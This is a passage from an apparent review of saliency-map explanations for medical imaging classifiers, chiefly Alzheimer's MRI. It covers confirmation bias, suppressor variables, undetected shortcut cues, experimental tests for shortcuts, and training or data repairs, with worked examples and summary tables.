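- The cue may sit inside the diseased anatomy, as scanner sharpness does at the border of the hippocampus.
- The scan on display may not contain the cue. If a network has learned to use both atrophy and a hospital's tag, it has only atrophy to go on when the tag is absent, and a faithful map of that scan will mark only atrophy.

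The last case is easy to overlook because neither the map nor the reviewer has made a mistake.

Researchers disagree about whether plausibility makes a map better. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists plausibility among the properties an explanation should have, because plausible explanations are easier to accept and interpret. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) objects that people who ask for an explanation want to understand the decision process, not to be persuaded that the decision was correct. The objection seems right when the goal is to find faults. A developer who adjusts a mapping method until its maps look more plausible may also raise $q_1$, which would make a plausible map weaker evidence.

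### Explaining away the odd marks

Confirmation bias is the tendency to accept evidence that fits an expectation and to look for faults in evidence that doesn't. Someone reading a saliency map may trust the method when relevance falls on the hippocampus and doubt it when relevance falls on the skull.

*Investigating the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Neuroimaging‐Based Dementia Diagnosis* applied eleven mapping methods to networks trained on slices of whole-head scans. Relevance was concentrated inside the brain, which the paper took as confirmation that the networks ignored the background. Some maps also marked areas outside the brain. The paper attributes some of these marks to enlarging the coarse Grad-CAM grid or to the choice of layer, and others to noise in occlusion and in LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model to the network's responses to altered copies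 of an image.

These explanations may well be correct. But if enlarging a coarse grid can move relevance from the brain to the scalp, it can also do the reverse, and the paper considers this error only for marks outside the brain. The maps also showed only the top 10% of relevance and no negative values, which could hide a weak dependence on the background. The networks' accuracy on scans from another study is better evidence that they were sound. The best single-slice network had a balanced accuracy of 78.7% on scans from its own source and 80.3% on ADNI scans.

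The paper also suggests that a finding is stronger when different mapping methods agree on it. But several of the methods that agreed use the same gradients, so they can share the same errors. Even such methods don't always agree. Siegel and colleagues found that maps of one network showed opposite results for the ventricles in multiple sclerosis.

Confirmation bias is most harmful when researchers choose the method after seeing the maps. Suppose they try five methods and publish the most plausible map. If each method independently gives a plausible map for 60% of shortcut networks and 80% of sound ones, at least one of the five will look plausible for 99.0% of shortcut networks and 99.97% of sound ones. The probability of a shortcut then stays at about 30%, so the published map provides almost no evidence. Real methods are not independent, so the effect is smaller but in the same direction.

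### A sound network with a suspicious map

The opposite error is to reject a sound network because its map looks wrong. This can happen even with a perfectly faithful map if the network uses a suppressor variable to cancel noise.

Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, explain the problem with a two-input model that follows earlier work by Stefan Haufe and colleagues from 2014. A version for brain scans needs one hippocampal voxel $h$ and one background voxel $b$. Let $y$ be +1 for patients and −1 for controls, with equal numbers of each, and let $n$ be Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1:

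$$h = y + n, \qquad b = n$$

The values are differences from an average brightness, so they can be negative. A network given only the hippocampal voxel does best by classifying every positive value as a patient. It misclassifies a patient whenever $n$ is below −1, which happens 16% of the time, so its accuracy is 84%. A network given only the background voxel has an accuracy of 50%, because the noise is unrelated to the disease. A network that computes $h - b$ recovers $y$ exactly, so its accuracy is 100%.

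The gradient of $h - b$ is 1 for the hippocampus and −1 for the background, so a gradient map marks both equally strongly. Gradient times input can look even worse. If a patient has $n = -1.5$, then $h = -0.5$ and $b = -1.5$, and the hippocampus gets a relevance of −0.5 while the background gets +1.5. On this map, the background appears to be evidence for disease and the hippocampus evidence against it. A reviewer would probably conclude that the network had reached the right diagnosis for a bad reason.

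The network used the background only to determine how much noise to subtract. The map looks most alarming in the 16% of patients whose hippocampus has negative relevance. The background helps most in these patients, who are exactly the ones a network without access to it would miss.

Wilming and colleagues describe a hypothetical physiological marker that reveals a disease perfectly, but whose normal level differs between men and women, who get the disease equally often. A model can diagnose more accurately by using the patient's sex to subtract the right baseline. A clinician who sees that sex influenced the diagnosis may wrongly conclude that sex is associated with the disease. Similarly, a network could use the skull as a baseline when judging brain volume.

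### The same map from a shortcut

Now consider a second dataset, in which the hippocampal voxel contains only noise and the background is darker in patients, perhaps because they went through a different scanner:

$$h = n, \qquad b = n - y$$

The best network for these scans again computes $h - b$ and classifies every scan correctly, but it now depends on a shortcut, and the hippocampus is the suppressor.

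| | First dataset | Second dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy from the hippocampus alone | 84% | 50% |
| Accuracy from the background alone | 50% | 84% |
| Accuracy from both | 100% | 100% |
| Gradient (hippocampus, background) | 1, −1 | 1, −1 |
| Covariance with the score (hippocampus, background) | 1, 0 | 0, −1 |

The two networks are identical, so any method that uses only the network and the scan must produce the same map for both on any given scan. The patient with $h = -0.5$ and $b = -1.5$ could come from either dataset. Even with unlimited time and a perfectly faithful map, a radiologist couldn't tell whether the background was a shortcut, because that depends on how brightness relates to diagnosis across the other scans in the dataset.

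*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) reaches the same conclusion from a mathematical analysis of a similar two-input problem. Several popular methods gave the suppressor non-zero importance whenever the inputs were correlated, and the paper concludes that interpreting their output requires knowledge of the data's distribution. It also questions the common practice of using faithfulness as a substitute for correctness. If a researcher blanked the background voxel in the first dataset, accuracy would fall from 100% to 84%. The drop would correctly show that the network used the background, but a reviewer could easily misread it as proof of a shortcut.

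### Methods that leave suppressors out

The quantity in the last row of the table, which Wilming and colleagues call the linear activation pattern, does separate the two cases. For a linear model, it is the covariance of each input with the model's output. It marks only the hippocampus in the first dataset and only the background in the second, because it uses the data as well as the network's weights.

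They compared it with other methods on artificial images of 8 × 8 pixels. The signal that distinguished the two classes occupied the upper left and lower left corners. A distracting pattern unrelated to the class occupied the upper left and upper right corners. A classifier could therefore use the upper right corner to cancel the distraction in the upper left. The researchers generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images each and trained linear classifiers, which were nearly perfect when the signal was strongest.

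The classifiers' weights, LRP, LIME and several other methods gave considerable importance to the upper right corner, which had no relation to the class. LRP gave that corner much more importance than the lower left, where there was signal and no distraction. The activation pattern and methods built on the same idea did best. For single images, however, two of these produced nearly the same map as for the whole dataset, even though the map barely resembled the image. Wilming and colleagues suggest that the statistics of the training data dominate these maps. If so, the maps would be poorly suited to explaining why a network misdiagnosed a particular patient.

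The activation pattern isn't a faithful map either. Suppose a ventricle voxel equaled $y$ exactly, and the network gave it a weight of zero. Its covariance with the score would still be 1, so the pattern would mark a voxel that the network doesn't use. The pattern would also miss a scanner that differs only in its noise level, because the average brightness of each voxel would be the same in both groups. Wilming and colleagues' definition of importance would include the scanner's effect, since it covers any statistical dependence between an input and the label. However, a simple covariance is not enough to test for such dependence.

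They treat such a dependence as a minimum condition for calling an input important. This makes sense for someone studying the disease, but someone looking for weaknesses in a classifier has reason to see suppressors too, because a network that relies on one may fail at another hospital. If that hospital's scanner software sets the background to zero, the network in the first dataset loses its noise reference and its accuracy falls to 84%. If the background there contains unrelated noise of the same strength, the network adds noise instead of removing it, and accuracy falls to 76%.

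The example also exaggerates how well suppression works. Thermal noise differs from voxel to voxel, so a background voxel can't cancel it in the hippocampus. Variation that affects the whole image, such as a change in overall brightness, is a better candidate. If the noise in the two voxels has a correlation of $r$, the best achievable accuracy is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-r^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A correlation of 0.5 raises accuracy only from 84% to 88%, while 0.9 raises it to 99%. How much real brain classifiers gain in this way is an open question, so a suppressor is a possible explanation for relevance in the background, not a reason to dismiss it.

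### Hidden cues in X-rays and dog photographs

Adebayo, who was first author on the weight-randomisation test, later studied with Muelly and other colleagues whether maps reveal a shortcut that the reviewer doesn't know about. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) used X-rays of hands, which show a child's bone age, X-rays of knees, and photographs of dogs, but no brain scans.

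The researchers planted one of three cues in a single class of training images: a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes, or a blurred background. To check that the network had learned the cue, they added it to images from other classes. A network counted as relying on the cue if adding it switched more than 85% of predictions to the cue's class, and as sound if no cue switched more than 10%.

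When the researchers knew about the tag and mapped images that contained it, the maps highlighted it, but so did maps of networks that did not rely on the tag. The table shows how closely maps of tagged images resembled an ideal map that marks only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. Integrated gradients, a method related to gradient times input, averages the gradient along a path from a blank image to the real one.

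| Method | Hand X-rays, network relies on tag | Hand X-rays, sound network | Dogs, network relies on tag | Dogs, sound network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

For dog photographs, gradient maps of the network that did not use the tag matched the ideal shortcut map slightly better than those of the network that did. This may be partly because the similarity measure compares whole images, so two maps that are both dark almost everywhere can score as similar. Even so, a reviewer who saw the tag light up would have had little basis for deciding which network relied on it.

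Adebayo and colleagues compared maps from the two kinds of network on images without the cue, to imitate a reviewer who has never seen it. For hand X-rays, the similarity was 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the methods and 0.75 for guided backpropagation. By the researchers' own rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, so most of the maps did differ, although the researchers conclude that the maps don't reveal an unknown tag. We can't tell whether the tag caused the difference, because there is no baseline from two sound networks with different starting weights. For the blurred background, which is the closest of the three cues to a difference in scanner sharpness, no method worked reliably, whether or not the researchers knew what to look for.

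They also ran an experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend each dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only some had been told about possible cues. Some saw only predictions, and others also saw SmoothGrad maps or another form of explanation. One of the other forms, TCAV, scores how strongly the output depends on a concept the user defines in advance, such as "tag". The table gives the median ratings.

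| What participants saw | Not told, sound network | Not told, shortcut network | Told, sound network | Told, shortcut network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The ratings support a weaker claim than Adebayo and colleagues' conclusion that no explanation was effective when participants didn't know about the cue. People who saw SmoothGrad maps rated the shortcut network one point lower than the sound one, while people who saw only predictions rated both the same, so the maps seem to have raised some doubt. But the shortcut network's median rating with SmoothGrad was 3, the middle of the scale, and someone who wanted to deploy it could easily have gone ahead. Only TCAV users who knew about the cue clearly rejected the network.

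We don't know how far this applies to brain scans. A radiologist would know that a hospital tag isn't anatomy, but most people also know that a tag isn't part of a dog. Scanner sharpness would be harder to recognise than either tag.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a score for how well any type of explanation can reveal a cue the user doesn't know about, and argues that some explanations may be effective. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the experiment on people, because maps can contain a measurable difference that a person doesn't notice. A hospital also usually has only one network to review, with no matching sound network to compare it with.

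Adebayo and colleagues advise starting with a suspected cue, finding images that contain it, and computing maps for the class it would favour. For brain scans, this means listing candidates such as mask errors, defacing marks and contrast agent before opening the first map. The method works only for visible cues. If a map marks the suspected cue, an experiment is still needed to confirm that the network relies on it, because maps for sound networks often marked the same cue.

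### Doctors' ratings of glioma maps

If experts could recognise a faithful map, they should give higher ratings to methods that score well on tests of faithfulness. In *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task*, Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2022) collected expert ratings and faithfulness scores for 16 methods. Their three-dimensional network used four MRI sequences per patient to distinguish lower-grade from high-grade gliomas, a type of brain tumour, with about 88% accuracy.

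Five trainee neurosurgeons and one neurosurgical fellow rated how closely the highlighted areas matched their clinical judgement. One doctor gave a map 75 out of 100 because it highlighted the tumour well on a sequence called FLAIR, but the doctor wanted it to favour the contrast-enhanced T1 sequence, which doctors rely on heavily for gliomas. If the network had mainly used FLAIR, a map that accurately showed this would have lost marks for it.

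To measure faithfulness, the researchers needed a network whose behaviour they knew. They generated artificial tumours that were round for one grade and irregular for the other. The shape matched the label every time on the contrast-enhanced sequence and 70% of the time on FLAIR. They then tested the trained network on tumours without the surrounding brain. It was 99% accurate when only the contrast-enhanced shape was correct and 0% accurate when only the FLAIR shape was, so it evidently relied on the contrast-enhanced sequence. The faithfulness score is the share of that sequence's positive relevance that fell inside the tumour.

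| Method | Doctors' rating (0 to 1) | Faithfulness score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 0.7 | 0.03 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.6 | 0.49 |
| Gradient | 0.6 | 0.19 |
| Occlusion | 0.6 | 0.22 |
| Gradient times input | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.1 | 0.42 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.0 | 0.02 |

The doctors' favourite method had one of the lowest faithfulness scores, and they gave guided Grad-CAM, which had the second-highest score, a rating of 0.1. Across all 16 methods, the correlation between the doctors' ratings and the faithfulness scores is about 0.27, which is too weak to distinguish from zero with so few methods.

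The comparison has limits. The ratings came from six people who apparently saw maps of just two patients, one whom the network had classified correctly and one whom it had misclassified. The faithfulness scores came from a different network, which received single slices with artificial tumours. SmoothGrad's 0.03 also conflicts with its first place in the benchmark by Siegel and colleagues, but Jin and colleagues discarded negative relevance, while Siegel's group converted it to positive values. The result is therefore better evidence that ratings and faithfulness can disagree than that SmoothGrad is a bad method.

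The doctors also disagreed with one another. Their Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.16.

Jin and colleagues then tested whether an implausible map could at least warn a doctor that the diagnosis was wrong. They scored how well the maps of real patients matched the outlined tumours, then compared the scores for correct and incorrect predictions. The scores differed by a statistically significant amount for 12 of the 16 methods, but they overlapped so much that a doctor could rarely have told from one map whether the prediction was correct.

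Jin and colleagues observed that the doctors tended to assume a map was completely faithful, and then accepted or rejected the network's suggestion according to how plausible the map looked. Five of the six doctors said they would consult a map to verify the network's decision or when they doubted it. Based on this study's results, the maps would have been a poor guide in either situation.

### What visual review has achieved

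Looking at maps is still a quick and useful way to find things to test. People who looked at maps noticed the source tag in the horse pictures, a problem that the excellent test score had not revealed. A mark on a tag or in the corner of a volume is also more informative than a mark on the hippocampus, because there is no obvious reason for a sound network to produce it.

Researchers can also check maps against a meta-analysis, which is more systematic than one reader's expectations. Leonardsen, Persson and colleagues (2024) did this in *Constructing personalized characterizations of structural brain aberrations in patients with dementia*. They trained networks on 854 people with dementia and 854 controls, matched by site, age and sex. The networks were 85% accurate. The average LRP map of correctly classified patients had a correlation of 0.64 with a map of dementia-related changes from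 a meta-analysis.

The comparison map from a network with random weights reached 0.40, and the one from a network trained to recognise sex reached 0.41. A substantial part of the agreement with known anatomy therefore does not depend on training a network to recognise dementia, so a reviewer who saw only the 0.64 would have been too impressed by it.

A second test gives better evidence of faithfulness. Leonardsen and colleagues hid the regions that a map marked as most relevant, step by step, and recorded how far the predicted probability of dementia fell. A summary measure of the fall was 0.231 when they used the dementia maps and at most 0.009 when they used the comparison maps. So the marked regions did affect the networks' predictions on average, at least for patients the networks had classified correctly. This doesn't show that every map is faithful, and the researchers say that the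 maps may omit some of the evidence in a scan.

Surprisingly, the hippocampus was not among the most relevant regions. Leonardsen and colleagues think the networks detect atrophy from gaps around a structure, which would put the relevance beside the hippocampus rather than on it. This is reasonable, but they didn't test it. If the maps had marked the hippocampus, readers would probably have taken that as further confirmation.

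The researchers also tested whether the maps help predict dementia in 1,138 people with mild cognitive impairment, 304 of whom later developed it. The network's output predicted who would progress within five years with an area under the ROC curve of 0.889, and adding a compressed version of the maps raised this to 0.903. The improvement is small but statistically significant ($p = 0.035$), which suggests that the maps contain useful information beyond the diagnosis.

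However, a map can be useful without being faithful. LRP maps can retain much of the scan's anatomy, which might help predict dementia even if the map misrepresents how the network used it. Repeating the analysis with compressed scans, or with maps from a network with random weights, would show how much of the gain depends on faithfulness.

*Investigating the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* reports that adding a map's average relevance to clinical data improved a prediction of who would develop dementia, raising the area under the precision-recall curve from 62.8% to 69.4%. According to the paper's results table, the maps came from guided Grad-CAM, which had failed the weight-randomisation test, although the text names plain Grad-CAM. The test group had only 56 people, and this was the best result among many combinations of network and method, so the gain may be partly luck.

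Leonardsen and colleagues also looked at the maps of patients whom their networks had wrongly classed as healthy, and couldn't distinguish them from the maps of healthy people. A reviewer who relied on those maps would have had no reason to question the missed diagnoses.

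## Confirming the cause by experiment and correcting the model

Suppose the saliency maps of an Alzheimer's classifier keep marking the scalp. The reviewer can hypothesize that the output depends on the scalp, and that the scalp predicts the diagnosis for some reason other than the disease. The first claim could be wrong because the marks are an artifact of the mapping method, and the second because the network uses head size to estimate how large the brain was before it shrank. Experiments on the network can test the first claim, but testing the second also requires experiments with the data.

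Few groups confirm the cause by experiment or correct the model. Vásquez-Venegas and colleagues found that most machine learning studies in medical imaging don't test for shortcuts. In the 37 papers they examined in detail, some detection methods start from the model, some from the data, and some from measures of uncertainty and bias.

### Testing the hypothesis

The easiest test changes only the suspected feature in the trained network's input and records how the score changes. The reviewer should remove the feature from scans that have it and add it to scans that don't, as with the source tag in the horse pictures. For example, a reviewer could replace the scalp in scans of 100 controls with a patient's and find that 40 diagnoses change to Alzheimer's. But any edit may affect the network's output, so the reviewer should also replace the scalp in the same 100 original scans with another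 control's. If that changes 35 diagnoses, the editing itself explains most of the effect.

The next test is to train a new network on the suspected region alone, as the Graz group did with the silhouettes. This shows whether the region contains enough information to predict the label, but not that the original network used that information.

Researchers can also retrain the network on scans with the region removed. If accuracy stays the same, the rest of the scan contains enough information, though the original network may still have used the region because it was easier to learn from. If accuracy falls, the region contributed something that the rest can't replace. Removing the region can create a new cue, as skull stripping does when it leaves the outline of each person's brain. Cutting a hole of the same shape from every registered scan avoids this.

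If a reviewer suspects that a scanner or hospital is the cause, they can try to predict it from the network's internal features, as Souza and colleagues did with a Parkinson's disease classifier. Successful prediction does not prove that the network uses this information for diagnosis. When Souza and colleagues retrained the last layer to predict sex, it correctly classified 92% of the men and 45% of the women, a balanced accuracy of 68.5%, so the features contained some information about sex. But Parkinson's disease was equally common among the men and women in the database, so this information could not by itself have helped with the diagnosis.

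This kind of test also needs a control. *Image-encoded biological and non-biological variables may be used as shortcuts* randomly assigned the same scans to ten artificial sites, and networks identified the assigned site only about 10% of the time, which is chance. Their 85% accuracy on the real sites therefore came from differences between those sites.

The most decisive test uses scans in which the cue is absent or reversed. In the earlier example, 90% of patients were scanned on scanner A and 90% of controls on scanner B. A network that had learned only to recognise the scanner would be 50% accurate on test scans where both scanners had the same mix of patients and controls, and 10% accurate where the imbalance was reversed. Blurry scans or patients who are harder to classify can push accuracy towards 50%, but accuracy far below 50% means that the network is relying on the cue, which now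 indicates the wrong class.

In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (2019), Viviano, Simpson and colleagues trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. In the training data, 90% of the sick patients had been X-rayed from one direction, front or back. The test data had the opposite imbalance. The area under the ROC curve was 0.20, so a sick patient's image received a higher score than a healthy person's only one time in five. When neither dataset had the imbalance, the area was 0.76.

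A milder version is to use a test set with equal numbers of patients and controls at each site. *A general prediction model for the detection of ADHD and Autism* proposes this because some of its sites had contributed mostly patients and others mostly controls. The Oregon site had 6 patients and 28 controls, so a classifier that recognised scans from Oregon and labelled them all healthy would have been right for 82% of them.

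The paper also reports a baseline that uses no scans, a linear model given only each person's site. It was 66.0% accurate for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and 55.0% accurate for autism. The models trained on MRI reached 67.4% and 64.3%. The gap for ADHD is only 1.4 points, although the paper calls both MRI results much higher, and site differences could account for nearly all of the MRI model's success on ADHD.

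### What each result implies

The table assumes equal numbers of patients and controls, and a network that uses the marked region in only one way.

| Test | Shortcut | Suppressor variable | Real sign of disease | Faulty map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alter the feature in the trained network's input | Score changes | Score changes | Score changes | Score stays the same |
| Retrain on the region alone | Accuracy above 50% | Accuracy about 50% | Accuracy above 50% | Could be either |
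| Retrain without the region | Accuracy falls on similar data, but holds or rises where the cue is absent | Accuracy falls wherever the same noise occurs | Accuracy falls everywhere, unless other signs make up for it | Accuracy hardly changes |
| Predict scanner or site from internal features | Succeeds if the cue comes from the scanner or site | May succeed | May succeed if sites recruited different patients | Could be either |
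| Test where the cue is absent or reversed | Accuracy falls, possibly below 50% | Accuracy falls if the noise no longer matches, but stays above 50% | Accuracy holds if the patients are similar | Accuracy holds |

The first two tests can't distinguish a shortcut from a real sign of disease, because in both cases the region predicts the diagnosis and the network uses it. Distinguishing them requires data in which the relation between the feature and the diagnosis is different, such as scans from a second hospital. If no second hospital is available, scanning the same people on two scanners a few days apart can help. Their brains will hardly have changed, so a consistent shift in the score must come from the scanner.

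A feature can also belong in two columns. For example, the outline of a skull-stripped brain may reflect both real atrophy and errors in the brain mask, and the tests would then give mixed results.

### Why blanking a region can mislead

Setting a feature to zero, the obvious way to alter it, turns it black, which can mean fluid in a brain scan. In the three-input classifier with $f = -2h + 1s + 3b$, a healthy person with a hippocampus brightness of 0.5, a skull brightness of 0.9 and a black background has a score of −0.1. Setting the hippocampus to zero raises the score to 0.9 and changes the diagnosis to Alzheimer's, as if fluid had replaced the whole hippocampus. If the reviewer instead inserts another healthy person's hippocampus, with a brightness of 0.48, the score is −0.06 and the diagnosis stays the same.

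In *Explainable Deep CNNs for MRI-Based Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease*, Nigri, Ziviani and colleagues (2020) object to occlusion because covering part of a healthy brain reduces the amount of brain tissue, as the disease does, and so may change the scan's correct label. Occlusion also produces a scan unlike any in the training data, and training does not determine how a network responds to such a scan.

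The same problem affects tests of whether a network relies on the scalp. A network trained only on whole heads has no skull-stripped scans in its training data. If its accuracy collapses on such scans, it may have depended on the scalp, or the sudden black border may have disrupted features unrelated to the scalp.

Filling the region with plausible tissue is better than blanking it. The average of many healthy scans is easy to compute, but it is smoother than any real scan, so a network that responds to noise or sharpness will respond to the smoothness. A generative model can produce more realistic tissue, but it fills in what was typical of its own training data, which may include the cue under investigation.

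### Swapping tissue between people

Nigri and colleagues avoid invented tissue by using another person's. Their swap test has four steps.

1. Pick a reference scan from the opposite group. For a scan classified as Alzheimer's, this is a control whom the network classified correctly. For a scan classified as healthy, it is a correctly classified patient.
2. Copy a small cube from the scan under review to the same position in the reference scan.
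3. Run the network and record the probability of Alzheimer's disease. Repeat this for every cube position to build a map.
4. Repeat with other reference scans and average the maps.

The researchers used cubes 20 voxels wide and five reference scans. They tried the method on four networks, which all received a block of 100 × 100 × 100 voxels from the middle of a skull-stripped brain.

To compare the swap test with occlusion, they first altered scans slightly and measured how much the maps changed. Maps of different scans differed by 30.6 on average. After a slight alteration, the swap maps changed by 15 to 17, depending on the network, and the occlusion maps by 25 to 42. For two of the four networks, a slight alteration changed the occlusion map more than switching to another scan did. The swap test is probably more stable partly because it averages over five references.

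They also ran both tests in reverse, replacing everything except the cube. A region that raises the probability of disease when inserted should lower it when it is the only part missing, so the two maps should be negatively correlated. The correlations ranged from −0.36 to −0.64 for the swap test and from −0.06 to 0.22 for occlusion. This comparison puts occlusion at a disadvantage, because a 20-voxel cube is 0.8% of the block and the reversed version blanks the other 99.2%. The results are good evidence that networks respond erratically to blanked scans, but weaker evidence that the swap test finds what the networks use on normal scans.

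The swap test also has weaknesses. Nigri and colleagues aligned the brains only with affine registration, so folds of cortex don't match at the edges of the cube, and the network may respond to the seam. Swapping a single cube also reveals little about a network that estimates noise from the whole brain. And copying a hippocampus copies its scanner's contrast and sharpness as well as its anatomy.

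A reviewer can separate the effect of anatomy from that of the scanner by choosing the references more carefully. Inserting a patient's hippocampus into a control's scan from the same scanner changes mainly the anatomy, whereas inserting one control's hippocampus into another control's scan from a different scanner changes mainly the image properties. If the second swap changes the score as much as the first, the network is probably responding to the scanner.

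Retraining on altered scans solves the problem of unfamiliar input, because the new network has seen such scans throughout its training. Retraining shows what a network can learn from the data, but not how the existing network behaves. A convincing case therefore also needs realistic swaps, tested on the existing network.

### Comparing two networks on the same patients

A reviewer has to decide whether a difference in accuracy between the original and retrained networks is larger than chance would produce. Suppose a group retrains a classifier without the suspected cue and tests both networks on 200 people, one scan each, at a hospital where the cue is absent. The networks disagree on 24 people. The retrained network classifies 18 of them correctly and the original classifies the other 6 correctly, so the retrained network is 6 percentage points more accurate.

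McNemar's test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven between two equally good networks:

$$p = 2\sum_{k=18}^{24}\binom{24}{k}\frac{1}{2^{24}} = \frac{2 \times 190{,}051}{16{,}777{,}216} \approx 0.023$$

The difference is significant at the usual 5% level. If this had been one of three planned comparisons, a Bonferroni correction would lower the threshold to 1.7%, and the difference would no longer be significant.

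Counting repeat scans separately would exaggerate the evidence. If everyone in the example had two scans and each network gave the same answer on both, the split would be 36 to 12 and $p$ would fall to 0.0007, even though the group had examined nobody new.

The test also compares only two networks, so it is worth repeating with other seeds. Tinauer and colleagues did this in their skull-stripping study, using pairs of networks. The two networks in each pair had the same data split and starting weights.

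The effect of removing a real shortcut on accuracy should depend on the hospital. Accuracy will often fall at the hospitals that supplied the training data, because the shortcut works there. A group that accepts a repair only if the original test score rises may therefore reject repairs that worked.

### Penalising relevance outside the brain

If the tests confirm a shortcut outside the brain, one option is to change what the training rewards. In 2022, Tinauer and colleagues computed a saliency map for every training scan while the network was learning, and added a term to the loss that rewards relevance inside the brain:

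$$L = -\sum_v m_v R_v \;-\; \sum_c y_c \log \hat{y}_c$$

Here $R_v$ is the relevance of voxel $v$ under the $z^+$ rule, and $m_v$ is 1 inside the brain mask and 0 outside. The second term is the ordinary classification loss. In it, $y_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the other, and $\hat{y}_c$ is the predicted probability. Because the total relevance is fixed, increasing it inside the brain reduces it outside by the same amount.

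The new term strongly affects the loss. If the total relevance is 1, moving 40% of it from the scalp into the brain lowers the loss by 0.4, as much as raising the probability of the correct label from 67% to 100% does.

The network still receives the whole head. The brain mask affects only the loss, so it creates no artificial edge in the scan, and the trained network doesn't need a mask. The table compares the best of these networks with two alternatives.

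| Method | Balanced accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network on skull-stripped scans, linear registration | 79.5% | 76.9% | 82.0% |
| Logistic regression on three brain volumes | 82.0% | 80.6% | 83.4% |
| Relevance-guided network, linear registration | 86.2% | 79.7% | 92.7% |

The 4.2-point improvement over the regression comes entirely from higher specificity, since the regression found slightly more of the patients. The improvement is also uncertain, because the results varied considerably across the five parts of the dataset. Treating these parts as independent gives a standard error of about 3.3 points. The lead over the skull-stripped network was 6.7 points with linear registration, but only 3.0 without registration and 1.4 with nonlinear registration.

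None of these figures come from a separate test set. In the group's later study of R2\* maps, a network trained with this kind of penalty was slightly less accurate than one trained on skull-stripped scans. The method's accuracy advantage over skull-stripping is therefore unproven, but in both studies it clearly beat networks trained on whole-head scans without the penalty.

The maps changed much more than the accuracy. The strongest relevance moved to the deep tissue beside the ventricles, and the most relevant 10% of voxels held about 75% of the relevance, compared with about 20% for ordinary whole-head networks. Tinauer and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including enlarged ventricles, white matter lesions, iron deposits and gadolinium left over from earlier contrast injections. If the patients had received more of these injections than the controls, the gadolinium would be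 a shortcut inside the brain mask, where the penalty doesn't apply.

### Does a better map mean a better network?

The loss rewards a good saliency map, so a good map after training is weak evidence that the network has changed how it classifies scans. Tinauer and colleagues also selected only networks with at least 90% of the relevance inside the mask.

A network can satisfy such a loss and still use the scalp. Suppose one of its units computes $\max(0, c - s)$, where $c$ is the brightness of a patch of cortex and $s$ that of the scalp. The $z^+$ rule ignores negative contributions, so it assigns all of the unit's relevance to the cortex. The map then shows no relevance on the scalp from this unit, even though the unit's output, while it is active, depends equally on the scalp and the cortex. Penalties on the gradient can also miss use of the scalp, because the gradient is zero where the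 response to the scalp has levelled off.

Nobody knows whether the Graz networks exploited this loophole. Giving them heads with exchanged scalps would be a simple way to find out.

Viviano and colleagues tested how closely better saliency maps are associated with better predictions. They compared five ways of discouraging networks from using anything outside a region marked as important.

- Shuffled background trains the network on images in which the pixels outside the region are in random order.
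- ActDiff shows the network both the intact and the shuffled image and penalises differences between the internal features.
- The adversarial method trains a second network to tell those two sets of features apart, and trains the classifier to prevent it.
- GradMask and Right for the Right Reasons both penalise the gradient outside the region, but they compute it from different scores.

One task was to detect an enlarged heart in X-rays from two sources, and the region was a circle that excluded the edges of the image. The other was the pneumonia task, where boxes marked the diseased areas. In both, the test data reversed a 90% imbalance in the training data. The table gives the average area under the ROC curve (AUC) over ten networks, and the overlap between the region and the equally large area with the highest gradients.

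| Method | Heart, AUC | Heart, overlap | Pneumonia, AUC | Pneumonia, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Shuffled background | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Right for the Right Reasons | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

Shuffling the background gave the best predictions for the heart but did not improve the maps. For pneumonia, ActDiff gave the best predictions, but its maps were slightly worse than those from ordinary training. GradMask gave the best pneumonia maps, but its AUC was 0.49, no better than chance. That is still much better than 0.20, so GradMask seems to have weakened the shortcut without teaching the network to recognise pneumonia.

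Maps and predictions did improve together on artificial images, where the network had to count crosses and the shortcut was a small box in a corner. Viviano and colleagues conclude that the cause of poor performance on new data may not always have a specific location, and they doubt that saliency maps can reveal whether a network has overfitted.

One can object that the overlap measures plausibility, not faithfulness, and that it can be low for a sound network that uses only some of the diseased regions, like the one Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues describe. The region may also contain shortcuts, which Viviano and colleagues acknowledge their methods can't remove. They used small, extremely imbalanced datasets that contained no brain scans, and they ask for tests in other settings before anyone draws a strong conclusion. Their results are still a good reason to judge a repair by the model's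 predictions on data without the cue, whatever the map looks like.

### Rebalancing the data

A more direct repair is to remove the association between the cue and the diagnosis. In the experiment with enlarged hearts, networks trained and tested on data without the imbalance had an AUC of 0.93. With the imbalance, none of the five methods exceeded 0.77. The test sets weren't the same, but a gap this large suggests that balanced data help more than any of these penalties.

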